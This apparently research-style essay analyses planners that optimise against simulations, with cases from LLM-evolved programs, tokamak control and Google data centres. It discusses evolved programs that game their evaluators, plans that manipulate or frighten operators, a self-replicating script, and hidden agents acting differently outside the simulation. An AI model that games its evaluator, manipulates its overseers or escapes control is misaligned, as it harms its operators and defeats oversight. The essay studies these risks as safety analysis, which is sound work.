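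Similar problems have turned up in ordinary software engineering. *Vulcan* (2025) used a language model to evolve rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory. The rules appeared to beat a simple baseline by 3% to 5.1%, partly because they under-reported their own memory use. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two evolved programs that benefited from missing checks on their output. In one case, the evaluator did not check that the number of items the program kept matched its budget.

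### Safer scores

The sofa verifier avoids the optimizer's curse. Let V(a) be the true value of a plan and L(a) a score that is never higher than V(a). The plan that maximises L has a true value at least as high as its score, however extensive the search. This requires a proof that L is a lower bound, and nobody can prove much about the airflow in a real building. A loose bound may also rank a mediocre plan above an excellent one.

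Designers who can't prove a bound often use an ensemble, meaning several models trained separately. A bad plan then gets through only if most or all of them overrate it. If five models each overrate one plan in a thousand, and their errors are independent, all five overrate only one plan in 10¹⁵. But models trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. If half the variance of the error is common to all of them, averaging any number of them can't bring the error's standard deviation below about 0.7 times that of a single model. *Decision System Engineering* adds that the winning plan's score exceeds its true value by an amount that depends on the variance of the score's whole error, not just the part that changes from one evaluation to the next.

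The statistical remedy for the optimizer's curse is to pull each score towards the average, moving less reliable scores further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the co-author of a paper similar to Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers used a method of this type, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The remedy can change which plan the planner picks only if some scores are less reliable than others. If all the scores are equally unreliable, it corrects the promised saving but leaves the plans in the same order.

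The designers could add an uncertainty penalty, for example by subtracting some multiple of the models' disagreement from each plan's score. This steers the planner away from plans that the models have little data on, but it can't detect an error that all the models share. *SAFER* (2026) discusses another drawback for self-driving cars: a planner that stays where its model has good data misses any improvements outside that data. Exploring would fill the gaps, but a car that explores will have failures, so *SAFER* stages the failures offline and has an expert annotate them.

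*Quantilisation* limits how hard the planner optimises. The designers choose a distribution of plans that they trust, and the planner picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution. If a share *p* of the distribution is bad, the chance of picking a bad plan is at most *p*/*q*, even if every bad plan has a perfect score. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is 1%, the chance is at most one in 10,000. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

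The planner gives up some quality in return. If the true values are normally distributed and the scores are accurate, the top 1% of plans are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than the average plan, while the best of a million is 4.9 better. Stopping the search after a hundred random plans gives almost the same trade-off. The chosen plan is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the average plan, and the chance that it is bad is at most one in 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that how easily this kind of search finds an exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how many candidates the search draws.

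One bad plan in 10,000 may still be too many, since a planner that runs every five minutes could produce about ten a year. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where the trusted distribution comes from. They warn that adjusting the risk setting seems to keep improving performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how a quantilising agent could adapt its own threshold.

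Checking the plans separately can help too. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in an evolutionary search, one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones. Its system, Vesper, has a second AI agent read the code of each program that passes evaluation, and bars any that exploit the evaluation from having descendants. The second agent could also make mistakes, and a search that continued until a program passed both checks would select for programs that the agent wrongly approves.

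### Can any grader withstand a strong search?

Some critics think none of these remedies addresses the real problem, which is the basic design. If one part of a system looks for plans that another part will grade highly, it is looking for ways to fool the grader, however simple the goal. A smarter grader won't necessarily help, because although checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, that may not be true when the writer is optimising against the checker. They would rather build an agent that cares about the result itself. Such an agent would have no reason to look for a plan that merely gets a good grade, just as somebody who wants to learn French has no reason to steal the answers to a French test.

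This argument is strongest when the grader only estimates success and the search covers a vast range of real-world plans. In logical Go, the rules define winning, so a final position that scores +1 is a win and the search has no grading error to exploit. The sofa verifier shows that a provable lower bound can also be enough. The data-centre planner has neither exact rules nor a provable bound, and I expect a strong enough search to find errors in its simulation.

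Even so, the outputs limit the harm such an error can cause. The most alarming examples involve plans that overwhelm a human judge's reasoning or build another AI, and a schedule of valve settings is too limited to do either.

The critics' alternative also has a drawback. An agent that is meant to lower the real electricity bill has an objective that depends on W, so it would gain from persuading the staff to switch the servers off. The sandboxed planner would gain nothing from that shortcut because its objective depends only on the simulation. For the same reason, it can't tell a real saving from a bug in the simulation.

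## What happens when a plan is carried out in a world the simulation only partly describes?

A plan can go wrong even if the simulation contains no errors. M might predict the electricity bill exactly but leave out something else that people care about. The planner will then sacrifice that thing for even a tiny gain in the score.

### Two cooling plans

Suppose the data centre's usual schedule, plan A, uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a day for cooling and starts each of the building's 20 pumps four times a day. Plan B runs the pumps in short bursts and starts each one 200 times a day. It uses 9,900 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1% less. M models heat, flow and energy correctly but doesn't model wear. Both plans keep the servers cool, so plan B scores higher and the planner returns it.

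At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, plan B saves $3,650 a year. But if the constant starting wears out each $10,000 pump in one year instead of ten, the company will spend $200,000 a year on pumps instead of $20,000, which is about $49 more for every dollar it saves on electricity.

Let w(a) be the wear that plan a causes and λ the weight people would give it. People want a plan with a high value of U(M(a)) − λw(a), but the planner maximises U(M(a)), which is equivalent to setting λ to zero. It would still prefer plan B even if the saving were only 0.01%. If every extra start saves a little energy, the highest-scoring schedule starts the pumps as often as the motors allow.

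Omissions from a simulation are harder to notice than errors in it. If a rounding bug makes pumps look free to run, the mistake shows up in the first electricity bill. But Plan B saves exactly as much as M predicted, so comparing the prediction with the meter won't reveal what M left out, and someone has to inspect the pumps.

### Plasma control

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network in a simulator and then ran it on TCV, a real tokamak in Switzerland. The plan here is a policy, a network that reads the machine's magnetic sensors 10,000 times a second and sets the voltages of 19 coils.

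The simulator modelled the currents in the coils and the balance of forces on the plasma, but not how heating changes the plasma's internal pressure and current. Training usually took one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of the simulator. The score rewarded keeping the plasma close to the target shape, position and current. A run ended with a large penalty if it broke an operating limit or entered conditions that the researchers knew the simulator described badly.

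On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. The researchers had checked that the network would run fast enough, and they did not adjust it after training. In the first demonstration, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the shape, within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

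Degrave and colleagues had to work around at least one omission in the simulator. When the current in a coil changes direction, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero if the requested voltage is too low. The simulator represented the power supplies only as a delay and an offset, so this never happened in simulation. The researchers added a penalty for currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction.

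A quantity can also be present in the simulation but missing from the objective. When the researchers specified only the plasma's position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma, which is easier to control because it lacks a vertical instability. This met the stated goal, but taller plasmas hold heat better, so it would not have suited an experimenter who wanted a hot plasma but left that out of the objective. This kind of omission is easier to catch than a gap in the simulation, because experimenters can see the plasma's shape in the simulated outcome.

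Later work extended the method to other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator that also models heat inside the plasma. The team tested its networks late in each discharge to avoid disturbing other experiments, and could leave a conventional fast stabiliser running alongside. One network kept the centre of the plasma on target under stronger heating than in its reference discharge, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

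Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a network to control a plasma's height in more than ten discharges. The network had control only during a preset window, after which the ordinary control system took over again. In the seven discharges they analysed in detail, the typical error was 1–5 mm, about the same as with the ordinary controller, and the network used less coil voltage every time. The training score did not include voltage, so a quantity left out of the score can still turn out well by luck.

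### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's data centres run a program called Borg that assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs with a language model, searched for a better rule for choosing machines. It scored candidate rules in a simulator built from historical records of jobs and capacity.

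The rule it found is a short formula. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms give higher scores to machines on which the job would use similar shares of the free processor capacity and the free memory. A machine where the job needs half of each scores −3. One where it needs 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, so Borg would choose the first.

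Engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it on all of Google's machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

Borg also limits the harm a bad formula could do. It first finds the machines that are available and able to run the job, and the formula only ranks those. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

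Rules that do well on average in a simulator can still give some users bad results. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules for which requests to admit to a batch of work on AI chips. They tested the rules on recorded traffic from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and compared them with accepting requests in order of arrival. Rules tuned for the best average rejected low-value requests to keep room for higher-value ones. On short streams of requests, the higher-value ones often never came, and the reserved capacity went unused.

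| What the search optimised | Average improvement | Streams on which the rule did worse | Average result on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from order of arrival | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| The same, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% worse |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

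Adding difficult streams didn't help, because the search could still offset losses on them with gains elsewhere. Scoring the worst 5% worked much better, though the average gain was smaller. Scoring this way corrects an objective that leaves out rare bad outcomes, but it can't protect against a kind of traffic missing from the recordings.

### A robot arm that plans with pictures

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that plans in a learned model. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the underlying network learned from over a million hours of internet video, then learned the effects of an arm's movements from fewer than 62 hours of robot video. A person gives the planner a picture of the goal. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts what the camera would see after each, and samples again around the movements whose predictions come closest to the goal picture. After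 ten rounds, which take 16 seconds, the arm makes one movement and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

The researchers capped each movement at about 13 cm, because the model's training data contained few larger ones. They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot videos. It always reached a target position, and it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, but it grasped a box in only 25%. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

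The score here is the distance between the network's encodings of two pictures. If the gripper cracked the far side of the cup, the picture and the score would stay the same.

### Randomising the simulator

Engineers have several ways to narrow the sim-to-real gap, and they catch different failures. One is to have the planner search with many versions of the simulator, M_θ, where θ stands for uncertain quantities such as the efficiency of a pump. The planner then maximises the average of U(M_θ(a)) across these versions.

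Suppose one cooling schedule scores 100 if the pumps work as specified, but scores −1,000 if they are 5% weaker, because a server overheats. A second schedule leaves a wider margin and scores 97 in both cases. A planner with a single simulator, in which the pumps work as specified, picks the first schedule. If the planner instead averages scores across many simulated buildings, and one in ten has the weaker pumps, the first schedule averages −10 and the planner picks the second.

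Degrave and colleagues randomised the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the distribution of its current, within ranges taken from past experiments. They hid the values from the network, so it had to learn to cope with the whole range of each. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026), a network trained in simulation kept control even after researchers biased its measurements and changed the physics model. That test was also in simulation, so it covered only changes the researchers had thought of.

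Randomisation therefore helps with quantities that M represents but might have slightly wrong. It doesn't help with plan B's pumps, because every version of the simulator leaves out pump wear. It also helps little outside the range of conditions it covers. Xing and colleagues' network held the plasma steady while the plasma's electric current was nearly constant, but in one discharge its control visibly worsened once the current began to fall. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this phase of a discharge.

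### Carrying out one step and planning again

The robot arm makes only the first movement of each plan before it looks again, which stops small errors from building up. If M underestimates warming by 0.1 °C every five minutes and the errors add up, a schedule fixed in the morning will be off by 28.8 °C the next morning. A planner that takes a new temperature reading every five minutes is never off by more than 0.1 °C when it chooses the next step.

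Replanning can even compensate for a crude model. Stein describes robots that cross an unfamiliar building by treating everything they haven't seen as empty space. They repeatedly enter offices that turn out to be dead ends, then update the map, return to the corridor and try another way. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a similar correction on Borg. When a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents, starts up, its predicted lifetime might be 0.2 days. If it is still running after a day, the system predicts another four days and updates its ranking of machines for new work.

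Replanning does not always correct a bias that M repeats at every step, though. In simulation, Xing and colleagues tested a standard controller, derived from a simplified plasma model, on a discharge it was not designed for. The plasma stayed well away from its target height throughout the 250-millisecond test. They then added a term based on the accumulated past error, and the plasma settled within 5 mm of the target after 79 milliseconds.

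Replanning corrects only errors in quantities that the sensors measure and M uses. A planner that doesn't account for pump wear will choose short bursts again every five minutes, even with accurate temperatures.

### A safety controller that can override the plan

The local controllers in Google's cooling system check each instruction against their own limits before carrying it out. A controller that measures temperature directly can react to an overheating server whether the cause is a bug in M, a broken fan or an open window.

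The controller can also catch an omission if somebody has installed the right sensor. A limit of ten starts a day for each pump would prevent most of plan B's damage, along with most of its saving, even though M still doesn't model wear. But engineers who think of that limit have already noticed the omission, and could have added wear to the simulation instead. The separate limit is still useful because a bug in M can't disable it. The controller is also best left out of M, since a planner that can predict the controller might plan around it, as the robot in Armstrong's grid world did with the camera.

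An override needs enough time to act and a safe state to put the system in. A cooling system can turn all the pumps on and wait for an engineer. Degrave and colleagues controlled a plasma so unstable that a small vertical displacement, if uncorrected, would have grown a hundredfold in about three milliseconds. No human operator could step in that quickly, and an automatic controller that took over would have to be able to stabilise the plasma itself. Xing and colleagues' preset window is a weaker protection than an override, because it ends at a fixed time however well or badly the network is doing.

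### An executor without judgement

A valve controller has no goals that could conflict with the plan, which removes one possible source of trouble, but it also has no information about the plan's purpose. It will start a pump for the two-hundredth time in a day just as it did the first time, and if a fault in M made overheating the servers look efficient, it would carry out the commands that overheated them.

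A human executor would probably object to both. People have many unstated requirements for a job, such as not wrecking the equipment, and often notice one only when a plan violates it. The technicians who carried out Google's cooling recommendations in 2016 could have refused a strange one. But a planner that runs every five minutes produces 288 plans a day, and a person who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them carefully.

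Reviewing a rule once is more practical than reviewing each of its decisions. For example, an engineer can read AlphaEvolve's four-term scheduling formula and see that it does not account for network traffic. Nobody can read the 266,280 numbers in Degrave and colleagues' control network in this way, so engineers have to judge the network by its behaviour in tests.

Companies differ on how much of this judgement to keep. Google Cloud invites AlphaEvolve's customers to deploy the finished algorithm directly into production. JetBrains, a software company, says in a testimonial quoted by InfoQ (2026) that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." Replacing the human reviewer with a capable AI system would restore some judgement, but it would also put a system with broad knowledge, and possibly its own aims, between the planner and the world.

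### Build it, find the discrepancy, correct the simulation

One proposal for engineering with sandboxed planners allows for an incomplete simulation. Engineers build what the planner designs and see whether it works. If it doesn't, they look for the difference between simulated and real physics that explains the failure, correct the simulation, and run the planner again.

The first networks for DIII-D were trained in simulated runs where the plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled, because the simulation included no external heating. When real heating kept the pressure up, the plasma's edge moved towards the wall. For a second set of networks, Subbotin and colleagues held the simulated temperatures and densities constant during each run. These networks kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the plasma's centre.

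Correcting the simulation can take many rounds. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the score until it led to valid solutions. This is partly because each correction usually changes the best plan, and the new plan may depend on a different omission. For instance, once M includes pump wear, the planner might start the pumps less often and save energy by letting the water stagnate, which encourages bacteria.

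The loop also works only if failures show up soon enough. Plan B's pumps last about a year. If the planner writes a new schedule every day, the building will have used hundreds of schedules before the first pump breaks, and it will be hard to tell which ones caused the damage.

Above all, the engineers have to be able to try again. Stein's robot can always walk back out of an office. Xing and colleagues report that 95 of 251 recent discharges on their tokamak ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, so the machine evidently survives most failures. But a violent vertical movement of the plasma can push on the vessel hard enough to threaten its structure, and correcting the simulation would not repair that damage. Even a small risk of irreparable damage adds up over repeated attempts. If the risk is 1% in each round, it is 39% over fifty rounds.

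When the first mistake could be permanent, a plan has to be checked before it is carried out. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind required the new circuit, which can't be patched once the chip is made, to pass verification that it still computed the right results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses the system regularly in designing its next generation of these chips.

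No such proof is available for a cooling plan, and the usual substitute is a small trial. Running plan B on one spare pump would reveal the wear within a year and cost at most $10,000, but it would not show that starting twenty pumps at once overloads the building's power supply.

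## Can a planner with no aims in the world produce a harmful plan?

Plan B wore out the pumps because the simulation left out wear. Including more of the world in M prevents some harm of that kind, but it also gives the search more ways to reach a high score. Some of those ways could do much more harm than breaking a few pumps, even if the planner has no aims in the world.

### The world as a logical formula

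The commenter on Skalse's post who suggested writing the world's dynamics as a logical formula was extending an existing method. For small planning problems, engineers already describe each moment with true-or-false variables and give a SAT solver a formula such as

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ G(sₙ)

Here *s* is a state and *a* is an action. I describes the starting state, T describes how a state and an action lead to the next state, G describes the goal, and ∧ means "and". The engineers read the plan from the values the solver finds for the action variables.

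Suppose that cooling uses 35% of the data centre's electricity, and that the best schedule would save a fifth of that, or 7% of the total. Suppose also that the formula models the operators, who will switch the servers off if they receive an alarming enough message. If the goal is to cut total electricity use by 5%, many ordinary schedules satisfy the formula, and the solver may return any of them. If the goal is a 10% cut, no cooling schedule is enough, so every solution has to reduce the servers' use, for example by sending the operators such a message. An ambitious goal can leave only harmful plans, and a solver with no preferences will then return one. The designers could add a rule that the servers must stay on, but the solver would then return another route that the formula allowed, such as frightening customers into sending less work.

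Another commenter correctly objected that this is still only a solver, since a program that tries every combination on an arbitrarily large computer could answer such questions perfectly without acting on its surroundings. So the solver won't disguise the alarming message or resist if the staff throw the plan away. If somebody asks it the next day how to protect the servers from alarming messages, it will solve that problem just as well. The formula also assumes that the actions are carried out, so a plan gains nothing from steps that persuade somebody to start it. But if the formula includes a chance for the operators to cancel step five, the plan may need an earlier step that stops them.

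The two positions are compatible. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system that outputs a plan for achieving something would behave like a world optimiser, and saw no conflict with the distinction. Whether the solver has aims of its own affects what it does to get a plan used, but not what happens once somebody uses the plan.

### A script for getting paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the forum writer Veedrac, makes a similar point with an imaginary language model. The model has better intuition than any person, but it has no goals, no memory and no conception of itself as a particular program, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts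 a copy of the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to implement each idea, and runs all the code.

In the story, the user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac considers what might happen if somebody did. It might crash, or it might place a dozen unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might write code to coordinate the pieces. Later pieces might spread to other machines, keep a shared database and shut down rival branches, until the collection was improving itself. The model would not have aimed at any of this. It produced the script because an agent is an effective tool for getting paperclips, and the model was good at finding effective answers.

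Veedrac argues that a planner is dangerous when it is extremely good at general tasks, because that brings dangerous options within reach. In this view, rules against particular options don't help much. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If the user wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines, and anybody with access to them could send instructions that kill everyone. Veedrac accepts, though, that people find it easier to refrain from a dangerous plan if no agent is pushing it.

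The first half of the story is convincing, because AlphaEvolve already gets useful results by calling a language model in a loop. The later stages are more speculative, because each needs a lot of untested code to work. The script also carries out the model's ideas without first scoring them with a verifier, as AlphaEvolve does.

### Plans for hypothetical situations

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a planner would be safer if it only answered hypothetical questions. Ngo imagined a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for reaching the goal. People could ask it about a situation they are not in. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences without being a *consequentialist*, a system that also uses that reasoning to choose its own actions and achieve its own goals.

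Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that the system might be noticeably less dangerous, but he had several doubts. Training on imaginary situations might not produce a system that cares only about imaginary situations, just as natural selection did not produce animals that explicitly aim at reproductive fitness. A plan that would kill or manipulate the operators in the imaginary situation might also do so in the real one. Somebody could also describe the actual world as the hypothetical situation, and Yudkowsky said the safe planner was "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous one.

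To describe the danger without assuming a mind, Yudkowsky suggested imagining a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs always lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no thoughts, but its outputs would be extremely dangerous. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search for paperclip plans could find it.

Ngo replied that it matters how the system divides its effort. Training might produce a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, particularly if it can return only a short outline. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on ways to kill its operators is lethal. A short plan isn't reassuring either, because the danger depends on how powerful a search was needed to find it.

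Much of the disagreement is about whether a planner can be extremely capable in one area without being capable in others. Yudkowsky compared such a planner to a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He thought this was possible in principle, but that the skills overlap so much that ordinary training would produce both. Ngo countered in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems had solved chess and other grand challenges with far less generality than people had expected. Yudkowsky also allowed that a superhuman theorem prover might plausibly work without being an agent, but he couldn't see how proofs alone would stop anyone else from building a disastrous AI, which was the goal he and Ngo were discussing.

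For the data-centre planner, Ngo seems to be right. Nobody can turn it on the actual world with one line of code, because M has no variables for staff or bank accounts. For a planner that accepts a description of any situation whatever, Yudkowsky's reply seems stronger. The protection comes from the difference between the hypothetical world and the real one, so it disappears when somebody removes the difference. (Planning in a deliberately altered model is an attempt to preserve it.)

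### A design that contains an agent

A planner can also return something that does its own planning. Suppose the engineers ask for a program to control the pumps, instead of a schedule, and score the candidates in M. The proposal to build what a planner designs and then correct the simulation came with a warning about this case. Trouble could arise in five steps:

1. The search tries a control program that contains an agent, with a goal such as keeping the energy reading low.
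2. The agent has no fixed beliefs about where it is, and works out its surroundings from its sensors.
3. In M it finds only pipes, pumps and heat. The best way to reach its goal there is to run the pumps well, so the program gets a high score.
4. The engineers test the program in M, see good results and install it.
5. In the real building, the agent finds people it can manipulate and computers it can break into, and it does those things instead.

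Unlike a deceptively aligned optimiser, the agent never has to pretend. It pursues the same goal in both worlds, and no test in M can reveal the problem because M contains nothing worth exploiting.

The planner in this story can satisfy the first three premises of the indifference argument, but the fourth fails because the ability that earns a control program its high score in M also lets it find outside shortcuts in W. An elaborate scheme to bribe the staff needs something that selects for its result, and an agent inside the design would select for it.

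How likely the search is to select such an agent depends on M. If M always represents the same building, a program with that building's details written into it will do at least as well as one that has to discover them. Randomising the simulator weakens this protection, because programs that work out which version they are in can then do better. But discovering people would take a much more general ability to learn than telling a weak pump from a strong one, and the benefits of that ability in M would have to outweigh its drawbacks.

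One remedy is to stop the planner from producing designs that contain agents, or to detect and reject those designs. But there is no reliable test for whether a design contains an agent. Even an ordinary controller may predict the effects of several settings and choose the best, as an agent would, and nobody can read a large neural network to see what else it might do. Restricting the output to a plain schedule avoids the problem, but then the planner can't design control programs.

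The other remedy is to allow agents, but only ones that direct their optimisation at the toy world and build only agents with the same restriction. If this worked, people could ask the planner to design a better planner and inspect the result before running it. A critic replied that the idea needed a specific recipe, or at least a proof that one exists, because otherwise designers might as well ask for an AI that is already friendly. The proposer accepted that finding one might be about as hard as building an aligned general-purpose optimiser, but intuitively doubted it. In practice, an installed controller also has to respond to real readings. If it interprets them as readings from M, it may respond badly to anything M leaves out, such as a technician closing a valve by hand.

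### Keeping people out of the model

Many of the most worrying plans work by manipulating people, so it might help to leave people out of M, even if M covers a lot of physics and engineering. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant recommend more work on AI systems that don't model people or their preferences. Their main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Reviewers can judge only whether its designs look good. If the system has learned what reviewers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the designs are good.

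Suppose half of the designs are good, and reviewers approve every good design and one bad design in twenty. An approved design is then good about 95% of the time. If the system shapes its bad designs so that reviewers approve all of them, that falls to 50%.

Leaving people out doesn't entirely solve the problem of designs that fool people, because engineers who reject bad designs and adjust the system until they like the results are also selecting for such designs. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker than in a search that optimises directly for approval, because it happens much less often.

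Kumar and Garrabrant also expect bugs to be less dangerous in a system that has no knowledge of people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, it is better for that objective to concern puzzles than human welfare. Another worry is that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Modelling people could also produce unexpected agents inside the system, since people are agents, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

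*STEM AI* is a related proposal to train a powerful system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that narrowness can reduce the need for a system to generalise well to unfamiliar tasks, but also limits its uses. How much this limit matters depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and whether the economy needs it. A system without knowledge of people could not negotiate, teach or manage a company, and would have trouble explaining its own designs.

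Keeping information about people out of the task is also hard. A transport system carries passengers, so a description of its task contains information about them. Even abstract puzzles can reveal something about the people who set them. Explicit goals usually leave out things people care about, so if the system can't learn those things from people, somebody has to write them all down.

The discussion of Skalse's distinction illustrates this trade-off with a cure for cancer. A system that models only tumours might find a cure that lowers the patient's IQ by 50 points, or one that nobody can afford. A system that models pain, prices and public opinion could find a better cure, but it might also be able to predict that nobody will get the cure if people turn it off five minutes before it finishes.

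Some scientific tasks need less of this knowledge than others. Yudkowsky listed several reasons why science is riskier than proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, but scientific results usually have to be explained to people. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means planning actions for their consequences. Analysing data from a particle collider that the system neither built nor ran would fall somewhere in between.

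Leaving people out of the simulation makes manipulation less likely, but the planner's output can still be harmful. A planner that simulates only chemistry can return a poison, and with no people in the simulation, nothing would lead it to rate the poison below a medicine that does equally well on the chemical test.

### How many outputs can people check?

If the list of possible outputs is short, people can check all of it before the planner runs. AlphaZero's list for chess has 4,672 moves, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would finish in about two working weeks. Once the reviewer had confirmed that every move only changes the position of pieces, they would not need to understand why the program chose any of them.

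Sequences are harder to check than single moves because there are so many of them. In Go there are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 moves from the list of 362, and some of them might spell out a threat. If the data-centre planner can turn each of 20 pumps on or off every five minutes, it has about 10¹⁷³⁴ possible schedules for a single day. Engineers can still rule out whole classes of schedules with a general limit, such as ten starts per pump. They can also inspect only the schedule that the planner returns, but this works only if they can understand what that schedule will do.

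*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records a disagreement about how much protection such inspection gives. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that a system that only states plans has to be more intelligent to cause a catastrophe than one that also executes them, because its plan has to be so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. He thought there was a reasonable chance that measures like this would be enough until AI systems could help remove the wider danger.

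Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans have to be powerful enough to save the world. A plan too weak to do much harm would also be too weak to help. Yudkowsky's example was a plan for building molecular machines, which might consist of megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators. No person could check what every instruction was for. Even reading a million one-byte instructions at one a second would take about seven working weeks. By contrast, a mathematician can check a hint about how to prove a theorem by trying it.

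Shah's argument seems right for plans that people can understand, and many useful plans are of this kind, including AlphaEvolve's four-term scheduling formula. The argument is much less reassuring when a planner's value comes from reasoning that people could not have followed.

### Asking for an answer from a random subset

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a method for getting useful answers from a powerful system that may secretly be choosing them for another purpose. The method requires a quick way to check that an answer meets the stated goal, but nobody has to understand the answer.

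Let S be the set of answers that are good enough, and let D be the set of dangerous answers in S. The method assumes that D is much smaller than S, because an answer that also serves a hidden purpose has to meet extra requirements. The users randomly choose a hash function *h*, a rule that assigns each possible answer a random-looking number from 0 to *m* − 1. They accept only answers with the number 0, which are about one in *m* of the total.

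The chance that at least one dangerous answer passes this filter is at most |D|/m, where |D| is the number of dangerous answers. The chance that no good answer passes is at most m/|S|. Suppose there are 10¹⁸ good answers and a million of them are dangerous. If *m* is 10¹², each of these probabilities is at most one in a million, and about a million good answers remain for the system to find. However clever the system is, it can't return a dangerous answer that the filter has removed.

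As *m* approaches the size of S, only about one good answer remains, so the result is close to a random choice from S. Fischer notes that this approximates quantilisation. Unlike in quantilisation, an untrusted system does the searching, so people can get something like a random good answer even when good answers are far too rare to find by random sampling.

The users must choose *m* without knowing the size of either set. If they set it too high and get no answer, they will be tempted to lower it and try again. A deceptive system could exploit this by staying silent until the filter is loose enough to let a dangerous answer through. Fischer suggests comparing several different systems, but regards the method as a last resort.

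The writer Gwern objected, in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, that dangerous plans don't have to be rare. Gwern imagined a plan to cure cancer that sets up a large computing project but never mentions changing a database's default password. Strangers find the database and copy the AI system from its backups. Most plans of this kind would contain a security hole like this unless somebody worked hard to prevent it, so picking one at random would not be safe. Fischer replied that defending against accidents and human hackers is much easier than defending against a superintelligent adversary, and that the method is only for goals that most good-enough answers achieve safely.

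The 10% electricity cut fails that condition because every solution interferes with the servers' work. If all the good answers are harmful, D is the same as S and the filter can't separate them. The method protects against a planner with a hidden purpose, but not against a goal that is dangerous to achieve.

### Proving that a plan is safe

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a scheme for checking plans by proof. A world model describes the possible outcomes of a plan, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model. For the data centre, the specification might be that no server exceeds 35 °C, and the proof might have to cover every pump efficiency between 90% and 100%. The planner doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the verifier rejects any plan without a valid proof.

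A proof about the wrong model can still mislead. The plan with two hundred small pumps would come with a valid proof that it uses no energy, because that is true in M. The usual answer is to have the world model give a range of outcomes for each plan. If the real outcome W(a) always falls within that range, anything proved about the whole range is also true in the real building. But the wider the range, the harder it is to prove anything. A model that covers everything the staff might conceivably do must include them switching off all the cooling, and no schedule is safe in that case.

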